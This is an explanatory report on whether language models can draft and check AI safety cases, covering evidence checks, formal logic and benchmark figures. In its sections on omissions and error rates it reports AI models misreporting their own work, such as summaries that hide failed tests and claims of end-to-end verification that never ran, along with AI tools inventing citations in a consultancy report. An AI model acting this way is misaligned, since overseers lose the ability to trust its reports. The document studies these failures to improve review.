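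A theory in this sense is a set of general rules about what supports what. Engineers first define its kinds of statement as triples of subject, property and object, such as "system, meets, requirements". They then write rules that connect these statements. One rule might split the claim that a system meets its requirements into a claim about what the system does and a claim about qualities such as speed and reliability. Finally, they name the actual system, its components, the available evidence, any known defeaters and the top claim. The program applies the rules and produces the structure of a case, with a diagram and a written summary. It can also generate every case that satisfies a given constraint, so that the engineers can pick the cheapest or simplest, and list evidence that no argument uses.

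One rule in the safety case for M would be that if a lack of practical skill is what holds novices back, a model that gives no practical help doesn't make the harm easier. A reviewer who rejected that rule would know immediately which cases depended on it. This is the method's main attraction for Bloomfield, who wants reviewers to concentrate on understanding the theories and whether they apply, and calls the rest "knitting".

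The method also has drawbacks. Theories are hard to understand, and each case needs theories specific to its subject. Engineers also have to translate claims from ordinary language into logic, and language models that help with this sometimes lose part of the meaning. Bloomfield presented the program as a research tool, without a reference case or scores, and expects the benefits to grow with the size of the case.

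### NASA's survey of the evidence

The US Federal Aviation Administration suggested in its roadmap for AI safety that AI could generate certification documents automatically. In 2025, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for scientific evidence to support using language models in certification. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they reported finding 14 works on language models and assurance cases, including four preprints, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating parts of an argument into formal language. A few proposed more than one use.

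Only eight of the 14 works described a study of whether the idea worked. Four tested models' knowledge of the notation, asking, for example, how many elements a goal structure has. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in manuals available online, so a good result doesn't show that the model can build a sound argument. Six tested whether a model could reproduce part of an argument or a list of defeaters that people had written. Others compared models or ways of prompting, usually also by how closely the output matched a human original.

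Graydon and Lehman have two main objections to the reproduction tests. The human originals came from academic papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating something it had seen. The originals were also small examples. A real aircraft certification has to meet several long standards on system development, safety assessment and software, and most of what those require doesn't appear in an example that size. They conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any field.

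Some critics question whether a model's draft should be compared with the work of an unaided engineer. Supporters of these tools argue that people make mistakes when they write safety cases, but people will still have to supervise the models. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people do it. An evaluation should therefore measure the whole process, including the human supervision, and compare it with engineers who have other aids. If models work by absorbing common patterns of argument, engineers could use a catalogue of those patterns directly, along with a checklist of common defeaters.

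### Whether newer studies answer the objections

Researchers have since moved to new reference cases and to a company's private documents, which answers part of the criticism.

| Study | Reference case | Could the model have seen it? | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* | Five, from published papers | Probably, in training | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo |
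| Odu and colleagues, on Apollo | One, by the researchers | Not in training, but the prompt held its source material | GPT-4o |
| Ikhwantri and colleagues, on PATROLIoT | None | Does not apply | Qwen3-Coder-30B |

GPT-4o can't have memorised the Apollo reference case, because the researchers wrote it for the experiment. But they gave the model the material they had written it from, so the model had still seen the content behind the reference case. PATROLIoT's documents were private, which makes them the better test of whether a model can work with unfamiliar material, but without a reference case the study can't show whether the agent performed as well as an engineer would have.

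None of these experiments tests whether claims stay consistent across a large safety case. The Apollo case covers one component in 38 elements. The PATROLIoT cases are industrial, but they average about five pieces of evidence each and deal with one requirement at a time. A case for a model like Mythos 5.1, whose system card alone fills more than 200 pages, would need its claims about misuse, deception and security to be consistent with one another.

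The models in these studies are also old or small. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even Ikhwantri and Marijan, writing in 2026, analysed cases that GPT-4o had produced. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o or Qwen3-Coder-30B and would probably draft better cases, so the published scores are a poor guide to what a developer would get from its own best model today. Graydon and Lehman's criticism still applies, because it concerns how the studies measured success, which a stronger model wouldn't change.

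In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, Seldon (2025) had models carry out hazard analysis and write safety goals and requirements from descriptions of real systems, and compared the results with the work of experienced engineers for relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. Seldon concludes that models are promising as aids to engineers but not as replacements. These outputs are only parts of a safety case, which must also use them to argue that the system is safe. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) reach a similar view of language models in safety engineering generally. They expect substantial benefits, but warn that models are a significant source of development risk without safeguards, and that engineers can go wrong by relying on them too much or by rejecting them without good reason.

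In a fairer test, engineers and a model would each write a full case from the same unpublished files, and reviewers would look for errors without knowing which case the model wrote. The test only works if reviewers can't recognize the model's case by its style.

### Telling machine-written cases from human ones

A program can apparently tell human-written cases from machine-written ones. Ikhwantri and Marijan represented each case as a graph, with its elements as points and its arrows as links, and converted the text of each element into numbers. They trained graph neural networks, which combine information about each element with information about its neighbours, to label a whole case as human or machine. Of their 46 human and 217 machine cases, they held back 11 human and 61 machine cases for testing. The abstract reports an F1 score of about 0.94, but in the detailed results the best networks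 reached 0.98, with an accuracy of 97%, which is consistent with two mistakes in 72 cases.

Because machine cases made up most of the test, even a useless classifier would have scored well. Suppose a program labels every case "machine". It finds all 61 machine cases, so its recall is 1, and 61 of its 72 labels are right, so its precision is 61/72, or about 0.85. Then

F1 = 2 × 0.85 × 1 / (0.85 + 1) ≈ 0.92

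The headline figure of 0.94 is therefore barely better than the result of doing no analysis. The best networks did learn something, since they made two mistakes where this program would make eleven.

It is less clear what the networks learned. Of the 46 human cases, 39 came from one drone project, with one tree for each safety requirement. Each machine-written case covered a whole product in Goal Structuring Notation, and none was a version of a drone tree. A network could therefore do well by recognising the drone project or its format, without learning anything general about human authors.

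Ikhwantri and Marijan attribute the result partly to differences in how the elements were linked. They used a tool that estimates which elements a network relied on, and found that the important ones were spread across claims, arguments and goals in human cases, but concentrated in goals and strategies in machine cases. However, the same analysis suggested that the networks relied much more on the text of the elements than on the links. GPT-4o had also added the links to the machine cases in a later step, and Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that the networks may have detected traces of that step.

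Their other experiment gives better evidence that human and machine cases differ in structure. They trained networks to predict whether an arrow should connect two elements, and scored them by how often they ranked a real link above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best network scored 0.855 on human cases when it was trained on other human cases, but 0.667 when it was trained only on machine cases. What it learned from GPT-4o's cases was evidently of limited use for predicting links in human ones, although the drone trees complicate this result too.

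None of this shows which cases are better, because the networks learned from labels that recorded who wrote each case, not whether it was sound. They could probably have learned to tell two engineering firms' cases apart in the same way. A case that concentrates on goals and strategies might have too little evidence, or it might be a clear case without padding, and only a reader who follows the argument can tell. Ikhwantri and Marijan accept this, and describe the networks as a diagnostic tool that could flag machine-written arguments for closer human inspection. The machine-written cases used in training all came from one language model, so the networks may do worse with another model's cases.

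### The struggle to write a case

Even if reviewers in the fairer test found no more errors in the machine's case than in the engineers', Bloomfield offers a reason to hesitate. He opens his talk by asking why an assessor might prefer the "worse" of two safety reports. The rest of the talk suggests that a decision-maker may learn more from a rough report by people who have thought hard about their system than from a polished one by people who haven't.

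Bloomfield distinguishes two ways people can struggle and still produce a good safety case. In the first, they struggle to understand the system, and working through that difficulty makes the case good. In the second, they struggle with long and complex documents, and the case is good despite this. People may also struggle and produce a bad case.

The safety case for M involved two kinds of work. The team had to work out what really holds novices back, and if they had left this to a machine, they might have produced the same text but understood the risk less well. They also had to draw the diagram, number its elements and update it for each new version of M. Leaving that to a machine would not reduce anyone's understanding of M.

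This understanding matters after the document is finished. Suppose that a year after M's release a company starts selling automated laboratory equipment that makes practical skill less important. People who worked out the assumption about skill themselves would probably realise that their case had lost its support, but people who approved a draft containing it might not, especially if they had read it once among dozens of others. Britain's nuclear safety principles, which Bloomfield cites, treat the safety case as a way for its owners to show that they understand their plant. Anyone who accepts that will automate the work differently from someone who thinks of the case as a document to deliver.

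### Leaving the thinking to people

The obvious response is to automate only the writing of the documents. Bloomfield proposes separating that work from the understanding that a case requires, and the theory-based program follows this division, with people writing the theories and the program combining them. After the Apollo experiment, Odu and colleagues recommend a similar split, in which engineers do the hazard analysis and gather the artefacts, and a model assembles the case.

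Graydon and Lehman doubt that a tool that leaves all the thinking to people would save much more than typing, because the thinking is the hard part of a safety case. The Apollo case supports this to some extent. Odu and colleagues found that gathering the artefacts took expertise in several disciplines, before GPT-4o wrote anything. Graydon and Lehman also worry that the thinking will suffer, since a finished draft makes short cuts more tempting. Reviewing a machine's draft as carefully as if writing the case may save little time, so a team that saves a lot of time may have skipped the thinking.

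Drafting with a language model probably saves more work than estimated when safety cases are long and change often. A developer that releases several models a year has to revise the same claims for each one, and much of that work is finding which test result replaces which. Retrieval agents could do a lot of this, as long as somebody checks what they find.

Clerical work on a safety case is harder to separate from the thinking behind it. Bloomfield lists an untested hypothesis that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". For example, a person filling in the context box that says who counts as untrained for M would have to look up who took part in the trial. They might notice that most participants were undergraduates around Boston and wonder whether the result holds for older people with a technical trade. A language model could fill in the box correctly without anyone considering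 that question.

Bloomfield found that discussing possible objections to a safety case with a model helped understanding, but was also "somewhat addictive" and could displace real thought. So how a team uses a model probably matters more than whether it uses one. If engineers write the top claim, the assumptions and the reasons why the evidence is enough before they ask for a draft, they have done the thinking that Bloomfield wants to protect, and they can check the draft against what they wrote.

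Software can't easily enforce this order of work. Ikhwantri and colleagues sensibly told their agent not to save a case until the user had confirmed it, but a user can confirm a case without reading it.

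## Checking that the evidence exists and supports the claim

Whoever confirms a machine's draft without reading it accepts the evidence along with the argument. The retrieval agent in the PATROLIoT study named a source document for most of its evidence, but such a pointer can lead to nothing, to a report on a different product, or to a study whose authors reached the opposite conclusion. Somebody has to follow the pointers, and it saves time to ask the cheap questions first:

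1. Does the source exist? This catches invented references and dead links.
2. Does the source contain what the document attributes to it? This catches misquotation, and real sources cited for something their authors never argued.
3. Does the number match the raw record? This catches copying errors, wrong labels and figures that somebody has since revised.
4. Does the evidence concern this model, this version and this use? This catches results borrowed from another system, and results that are out of date.
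5. Did the writer leave out contrary evidence? This catches selective reporting.

In a long document, a reviewer may only have time to put a sample of the statements through all five.

### References that led nowhere

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to carry out an independent assurance review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software behind the conditions on welfare payments. The department wanted to know whether the system was operating as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The report was 237 pages long and cost about US$290,000, according to Fortune (2025).

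The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Urgent response requested* (2025) contains letters and emails that the department had to disclose under freedom of information law. It opens with a journalist's enquiry of 22 August, which passed on a welfare academic's doubts about the references in a Deloitte report. Deloitte had cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the Australian constitution. An article by Carolyn Adams, cited with volume and page numbers, also appeared not to exist.

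The fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte had cited it to support advice about modular software design, but according to the enquiry, Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Anyone who looked up the other three references would have found the problem within minutes. A reviewer who looked up Carney's journal, volume and page would have found a real article, and might have stopped there without noticing that it didn't support the advice.

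Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which appears in the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025). The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. Just before delivering the report, the team also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to complete and format the citations. It regarded both tasks as publishing work. For the citations, it gave the tool the full source list, the draft citations and a style guide. Deloitte said its investigation had confirmed that the AI tools produced the citation errors. People had reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes, but not all.

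The employment department's deputy secretary objected to this account, writing that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and the firm had to pay a partial refund. In October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the September letter, which described a review in line with the firm's training and policies. A statement that somebody reviewed a document is weak evidence that they checked its sources.

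On 26 September Deloitte sent a corrected report with amended footnotes, a revised court summary and a new note about the agreed use of AI on the code. Fortune reported that the original summary had contained a made-up quotation from the judgment. The list of changes does not mention a note about the AI that had worked on the citations. Deloitte insisted that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, which may be true, since much of the review consisted of comparing code with legislation. If so, the invented works had never supported the findings, and readers could not have known that. In a safety case, a writer who has to delete a piece of evidence must replace it or give up the claim that rested on it.

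Deloitte's in-house platform ran on old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The way the errors got in is still relevant, because completing citations is the sort of clerical job a team would hand over without worrying.

### Numbers that change after publication

Checking a number against its record works only if the record doesn't change. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, several of the published scores changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page.

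| Score in OpenAI's announcement | First version | Later that day | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Hard mathematics test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Hard mathematics test, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the software around it and the run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. A safety engineer who copied the 2% into a document that evening would have matched the published page, but the figure would have been out of date by the next day.

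Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that GPT-6 Astra's system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a change in the measured hallucination rate is due to chance. With 200 questions, a model whose true rate is 4.2% would score anywhere from about 1.4% to 7% by chance, so chance could explain a result of 2%. With 5,000 questions, the range would shrink to about 3.6% to 4.8%, and chance would not explain that result. A reviewer should therefore ask for the log of the run, with the model's identifier, the settings, and every question and answer, instead of relying on a web page.

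Anthropic's corrections are easier to study because it prints them at the front of its system cards. It published the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and corrected the executive summary on June 25. The summary had put the risk from misalignment at "low", while the analysis in the body had put it at "very low". For sixteen days, people who read only the summary got a conclusion that Anthropic had not reached. Anthropic later raised its estimate to "low", after the break-ins, but for other reasons. This mistake overstated the risk, and one that understated it would be more dangerous. A reviewer can catch either kind without outside sources by comparing the summary with the body.

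Other corrections appear in the same card and in the Claude Mythos Preview card, which Anthropic corrected the day after its release in April.

| What Anthropic corrected | The fault |
|---|---|
| A broken link | Readers could not reach the source |
| A quotation credited to Mythos Preview | The words were real, but Claude Opus 4.6 had produced them |
| Charts labelled "Mythos" that should have read "Fable" | The two have the same underlying model but different safeguards |
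| The effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on a business simulation | "Max" should have been "high" |
| The account of how Anthropic graded a design test | It described a change that the published runs had not used |
| Findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator | They came from an earlier version of its report |

A program that compared scores with logs would have found no error in the design test, because the scores were real and only the description of the method was wrong. Anthropic doesn't explain how any of these mistakes arose, so we can't tell from them whether machines or people make more. They do show what gets past the reviewers of a long and fairly careful document, though the list includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

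The corrections also make the card harder to cite precisely, because Anthropic kept June 9, 2026 on the cover of the corrected versions. A copy with only the first round of corrections, from June 11, still has the wrong risk rating in its summary, so two people can cite the same title and date but quote different ratings. A careful writer records the date of the latest correction or, better, stores a copy of the file.

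### A real trial of the wrong models

The evidence in the case for M easily passes the first three questions. Hong and colleagues ran the trial and reached the conclusion that the developer cites, and their percentages follow from their counts, so checking the citation would reveal no errors.

But the participants worked with models from the summer of 2025. If M comes out in December 2026, the trial will have tested systems more than a year older, and developers' assessments of newer models are less reassuring. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, like Mythos 5.1, as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It cited as evidence strong results from experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities, and from a planning exercise in which pairs of people worked with it for two days. Graders estimated that each pair had produced 40 to 95 working days' worth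 of output. Teams with general biology doctorates did better overall than teams of plant disease specialists, even though the exercise was about plant disease. Anthropic wrote that, given results like these, it would put the model in this category by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary".

The case for M includes the sub-claim "M gives novices no significant practical help", but this rests on a trial of older models in which nobody used M, so the evidence for it is not compelling. It doesn't follow that M is dangerous. The people in the planning exercise had doctorates, so their results are weak evidence about novices, and Anthropic has treated many earlier models the same way out of caution.

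Evidence that a model is dangerous usually stays relevant longer than evidence that it is safe. If the summer 2025 models had clearly helped novices, that result would still count against M, since a stronger model would presumably help at least as much. A finding that a model did not help carries over only to models that are no more capable. Safety cases depend heavily on such findings, so their evidence tends to become outdated as models improve.

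Some mismatches are harmless. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, so if M has its classifiers on, the difference favours the developer. The developer could also try to argue that the study's results apply to M by showing that M does no better than the 2025 models on quick tests of laboratory knowledge, but a leading model released in late 2026 would almost certainly do better.

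Repeating the trial would settle the matter properly, but the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 by early September and Mythos 5.2 in November. At that pace, trials on people will often finish after the next model is out. A developer that wants to rely on them has to delay the release or base its safety argument on something else, as Anthropic does with its safeguards.

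### What the writer left out

The case for M has another fault, which a reviewer would miss by comparing the claim only with the cited sentence. The developer used the first half of Hong and colleagues' conclusion but left out the second, that the models brought a modest benefit. A reviewer who read the whole abstract would notice the omission and would probably want the claim reworded to account for the benefit.

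Models also leave things out, sometimes because they never looked. Anthropic's Mythos 5 card describes how the model monitored the release of a software change. Claude told the user that the release looked healthy, with no errors so far. It had searched the logs for one type of error and correctly found none, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. It later undercounted the affected requests by a factor of about 20. Checking the reported zero against the log for that one error type would have confirmed it.

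Reporting only the best of several results is a subtler form of omission. Forlini reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carried the notice "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The maximum is the right figure for a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, because an attacker will use whichever setting works best. For a claim that a model is reliable, it makes the model look better than it is for most users, who will have some other setting. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, the test's creators measured 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. Both figures are correct, but a safety document that gave only the 63% would understate what the model can do.

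To find omissions, a reviewer needs a list of every test the developer ran, including those it abandoned, and must also look for outside studies that contradict the developer's conclusion. Some writers make this easier by including the evidence against their own conclusions. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold, for novel weapons, it listed the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, starting with the planning exercise, alongside its reasons for thinking otherwise, such as the model's poor strategic judgement. Readers can disagree with how Anthropic weighed this evidence without having to search for it themselves.

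### How often current models make these mistakes

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how readily AI models guess. Models answer factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half the questions it didn't get right, not to half of all the questions.

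In autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The September figures are only roughly comparable with the others, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and this allows a fuller comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must have answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. The other 32% were not correct, so its hallucination rate was about 22/32, or 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, let *c* be the share of correct answers:

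*c* − 0.11 × (1 − *c*) = 0.54, so *c* = 0.65/1.11 ≈ 0.59

Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Carbon's tendency to leave questions unanswered is better for drafting a safety document, because a reviewer can see a gap and ask about it, while a confident wrong answer looks the same as a correct one.

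These rates indicate what a model may do when the company's files don't contain the answer. They do not predict how many references it would invent in a draft, since a drafting agent can usually search those files. One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to this situation, using 500 prompts that refer to something missing, such as an attachment that was never included. The model ought to ask for the missing item. Mythos 5 did well in 82% of cases, against 91% for the older Opus 4.8. In the other 18%, Mythos 5 made something up. Anthropic links this to a greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also gave Mythos 5 more correct answers on factual questions.

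Figures with the same name may not be comparable. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in the same month that Artificial Analysis reported 51%. The firms used different questions, and only Artificial Analysis published an exact definition. A cited hallucination rate is therefore of little use to readers unless they know whose test produced it.

Summaries of a model's own work matter even more for safety documents, because they often become audit records. Anthropic tested this with coding transcripts that contained clear failures, such as tests that did not pass or features that the model had not built. It asked each model to summarise the work as if the model had done it, sometimes with a compliment on the good job, and counted the summaries that failed to mention the failures. In the system card's text Anthropic says only that earlier Claude models gave dishonest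 summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's blog post, lists the values from the accompanying chart:

| Model | Misleading summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

The blog presents the drop from 65.2% to 4.6% as an order-of-magnitude gain. The gain is real, but most of it came before Fable 5, which did slightly worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic also picked only transcripts in which the original model had misled the user, so 65.2% is far higher than Sonnet 4.6's rate would be across ordinary work. But the transcripts were shorter than similar failures in real use, and Anthropic expects these problems to be most likely in long sessions.

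Anthropic had Claude search for clear problems in 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 inside the company. In 41 of them (4.6%) the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 (1.8%) it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one of those 16, the model rebuilt a revenue report and told the user that it had verified it "end-to-end". It had never run the report, which failed as soon as the user ran it. Claude may have missed other cases, so these counts are better read as minimums.

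The 4.6% here and the 4.6% for Fable 5's summaries are equal by coincidence. They measure different kinds of error in different configurations of the model. A program that checked only whether "4.6%" appeared in the source material would accept either figure in place of the other.

### What software can settle

Software can do parts of the work exactly, meaning that it gives the same answer every time and anyone can rerun it.

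| Question | What software can do exactly | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open every link, and compare author, title, year and page with a library catalogue | Whether an unlisted internal report is genuine |
| Does it contain what the document attributes to it? | Find a quotation word for word | Whether a paraphrase is fair, and what the author was arguing |
| Does the number match? | Recalculate it from the log, and compare the summary with the body | Whether the test measures what its name suggests |
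| Is it about this model, version and use? | Compare model identifiers, settings and dates | Whether a result for one model carries over to another |
| Is contrary evidence missing? | List the logged runs that the document never mentions | Whether any of them, or any outside study, would change the conclusion |

The exact checks work only if the records have the right labels. If a log stores the model's identifier and settings with every score, a program can flag the trial in the case for M, because M is not among the models tested. If the log contains only a score, a person has to work out which model and settings produced it. A developer can also have the document take its figures directly from the log, which prevents copying errors but reproduces any error in the log.

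A language model can help fill in the right-hand column by pointing out doubtful paraphrases, but its verdicts are sometimes wrong. The small support-checking model in the PATROLIoT study, for instance, misjudged about one pair of statements in eight.

Tests of professional work have begun to treat invented facts more strictly. Artificial Analysis's benchmark of legal assignments, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, compares every finished document with the source files and gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. In November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on this benchmark. That comparison doesn't show how many documents still fail, since a rise from 5% to 11% or from 40% to 85% would more than double the pass rate.

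The no-credit rule would suit safety documents too. A reviewer who finds one invented source should send the whole document back, because whatever let that one through has probably let others through. The enquiry about Deloitte's report listed four bad references, and when Deloitte checked the rest it found more errors.

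## Checking the argument: formal logic and machine-generated objections

A safety case can cite real evidence accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The case for M does this when it uses a trial of models from summer 2025 to support a claim about a newer model. Engineers can look for such faults by translating the argument into formal logic, so that a program can test whether the conclusion follows, or by asking a language model for objections to the argument.

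### Turning the case for M into logic

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. To let a program test this, somebody has to rewrite each claim in a language with exact rules. The core of the case for M would look like this:

| Part of the case | In English | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mid-2025 models give novices no significant practical help | For every x: if Model(x) and Mid2025(x), then not Helps(x) |
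| Assumption | A model that gives no such help does not make the weapon easier to produce | For every x: if Model(x) and not Helps(x), then not Easier(x) |
| Fact | M is a model | Model(M) |
| Conclusion | M does not make the weapon easier to produce | Not Easier(M) |

A program called a solver then looks for a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Here it finds one in which M is not a mid-2025 model, it helps novices, and it makes the weapon easier to produce. The premises don't rule that out, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

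Now suppose the translation of the evidence omits "mid-2025" and reads "for every x: if Model(x), then not Helps(x)". M is a model, so M doesn't help novices, and so M doesn't make the weapon easier to produce. The solver finds no situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, and it reports a valid proof. Every step is correct, but the first premise goes far beyond what the trial found, and a solver doesn't check whether its premises are true.

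The faithful translation is more useful even though the proof fails, because the engineers can see that they need another premise, such as "M helps novices no more than the mid-2025 models did", and evidence for it.

### A trial with 285 real claims

Theory-based synthesis and other methods that use programs to reason about a safety case depend on this translation, so Bloomfield tested how well a language model does it. He gave 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases to Google's Gemini Pro, which turned each one into a triple of subject, verb and object, then back into English. People and machines compared each original claim with its reconstruction and sorted the claims into three groups.

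| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

The model handled short declarative sentences well. In the 36 failures, it mostly dropped qualifiers and context. For example, it shortened "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities" and omitted "necessary to support safe operations" from another claim. Some inputs were headings with no verb, such as one that began "Periodic review", and the model added its own verb.

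The format explains part of the loss. A triple such as "models, do not help, novices" has no place for a date, so "mid-2025" must be added to the subject's name or dropped. Bloomfield recommends using a richer format, screening out incomplete sentences beforehand and giving the model clear instructions on negation. He also suggests that a claim that is hard to formalise may need attention, since it may also be too complicated or vague for human readers.

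An error rate of 13% matters more in a whole case than in a single claim. If the errors were independent, ten claims would all keep their meaning only about a quarter of the time (0.874¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). Gemini Pro in early 2025 was much weaker than current models, but newer systems also make translation errors. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that 19% of the statements a leading system formalised from graduate-level analysis had changed meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that some models leave parts of a sentence unformalised.

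### Why translating back hides mistakes

Translating the logic back into English, as Bloomfield did, lets people check it without reading formulas. This works well for large losses of meaning, and anyone who compared "complexities" with the original would notice the difference. But the English version describes the formula, so a plausible mistake in the formula produces a plausible sentence. Bloomfield's example is the heading "Threat assessment by system architecture". If the model wrongly supplied the verb "is adequate" when the writer meant "is performed", the reconstruction would repeat "is adequate", and a reader might take that as confirmation.

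Translating back can even make a wrong formula look correct. Suppose the evidence for M becomes "for every x: if Model(x), then not HelpsMid2025Novices(x)". A solver treats the property's name as an arbitrary label, so the formula covers every model, including M. But a language model reads the label and writes "mid-2025 models do not help novices". The reader sees that this matches the original sentence and approves a formula with no date restriction. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where errors from the original translation can disappear on the way back, so checks of this kind often miss incorrect statements.

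This also affects Bloomfield's own figures. His 13% counts only the errors that showed up in the reconstructed English, so the true share of bad formulas could be higher. It could also be lower, because the model may have lost some of the meaning when translating a correct formula back into English.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, added a further step. After translating a rule into logic and back into English, a model translates the English into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, a model tries to find the faulty translation and redo it. The researchers tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes. Depending on the model and the code, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at the first attempt, and between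 79% and 86% passed after repairs.

The check can miss a dropped condition. If the original translation leaves out "mid-2025", the English and the second formula will leave it out too, and the solver will correctly find the two formulas equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this. A separate language model classified about 16% of the rules that passed as having drifted from the original text, but that model is itself unreliable on legal language. In a small blind check, one of the researchers found faults in three of 11 formulas that had failed and a minor fault in one of 14 that had passed. Passing is therefore some evidence of a good translation, but the researchers warn against using the output in safety case documentation without review by an independent expert in formal methods.

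### Which mistakes are dangerous

An imperfect translation into formal logic can still be safe if it errs in the right direction. Acar and Goldweber (2026) work this out for security rules at Amazon Web Services in *Safe Autoformalization*. A formula people rely on must be no stronger than what they know, and a formula they promise to meet must be at least as strong as what they intend to promise. In a safety case, people rely on the evidence and promise the top claim.

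| | Formula stronger than the English | Formula weaker than the English |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Dangerous: the proof uses something nobody has shown | Safe: the proof may fail for lack of support |
| Top claim | Safe: the developer has to prove more than necessary | Dangerous: the proof establishes less than readers think |

Dropping "mid-2025" from the evidence is dangerous because it turns the evidence into a stronger claim than the original. In the top claim, the danger is adding a qualifier. If the translated conclusion covered only M with its safeguards on, a proof of it would not cover the case in which somebody steals M and removes the safeguards.

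Acar and Goldweber use this to choose between rival translations. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them from weaker to stronger. When the English sentence states evidence, the search starts from weak candidates that the sentence clearly supports and moves up one step at a time. At each step a language model checks whether the sentence also supports what the stronger formula adds. In the trial example, one step would lead from "mid-2025 models do not help" to "no model helps", and the model would have to judge whether the trial also covered models from other periods. Such a question is much easier to answer correctly than whether a whole formula is faithful. If the model wrongly answers "no", the engineers get a weaker formula than they could have had, but a wrong "yes" gives them one that the evidence does not support.

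In 20 cases that experts assessed, the method never chose an unsafe formula, while picking the most common candidate was unsafe in 25% of them. With so few cases, the method's true rate of unsafe choices could still be as high as about one in seven. Among 152 further statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they checked by hand only those that a language model had flagged.

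### The comparison with mathematics

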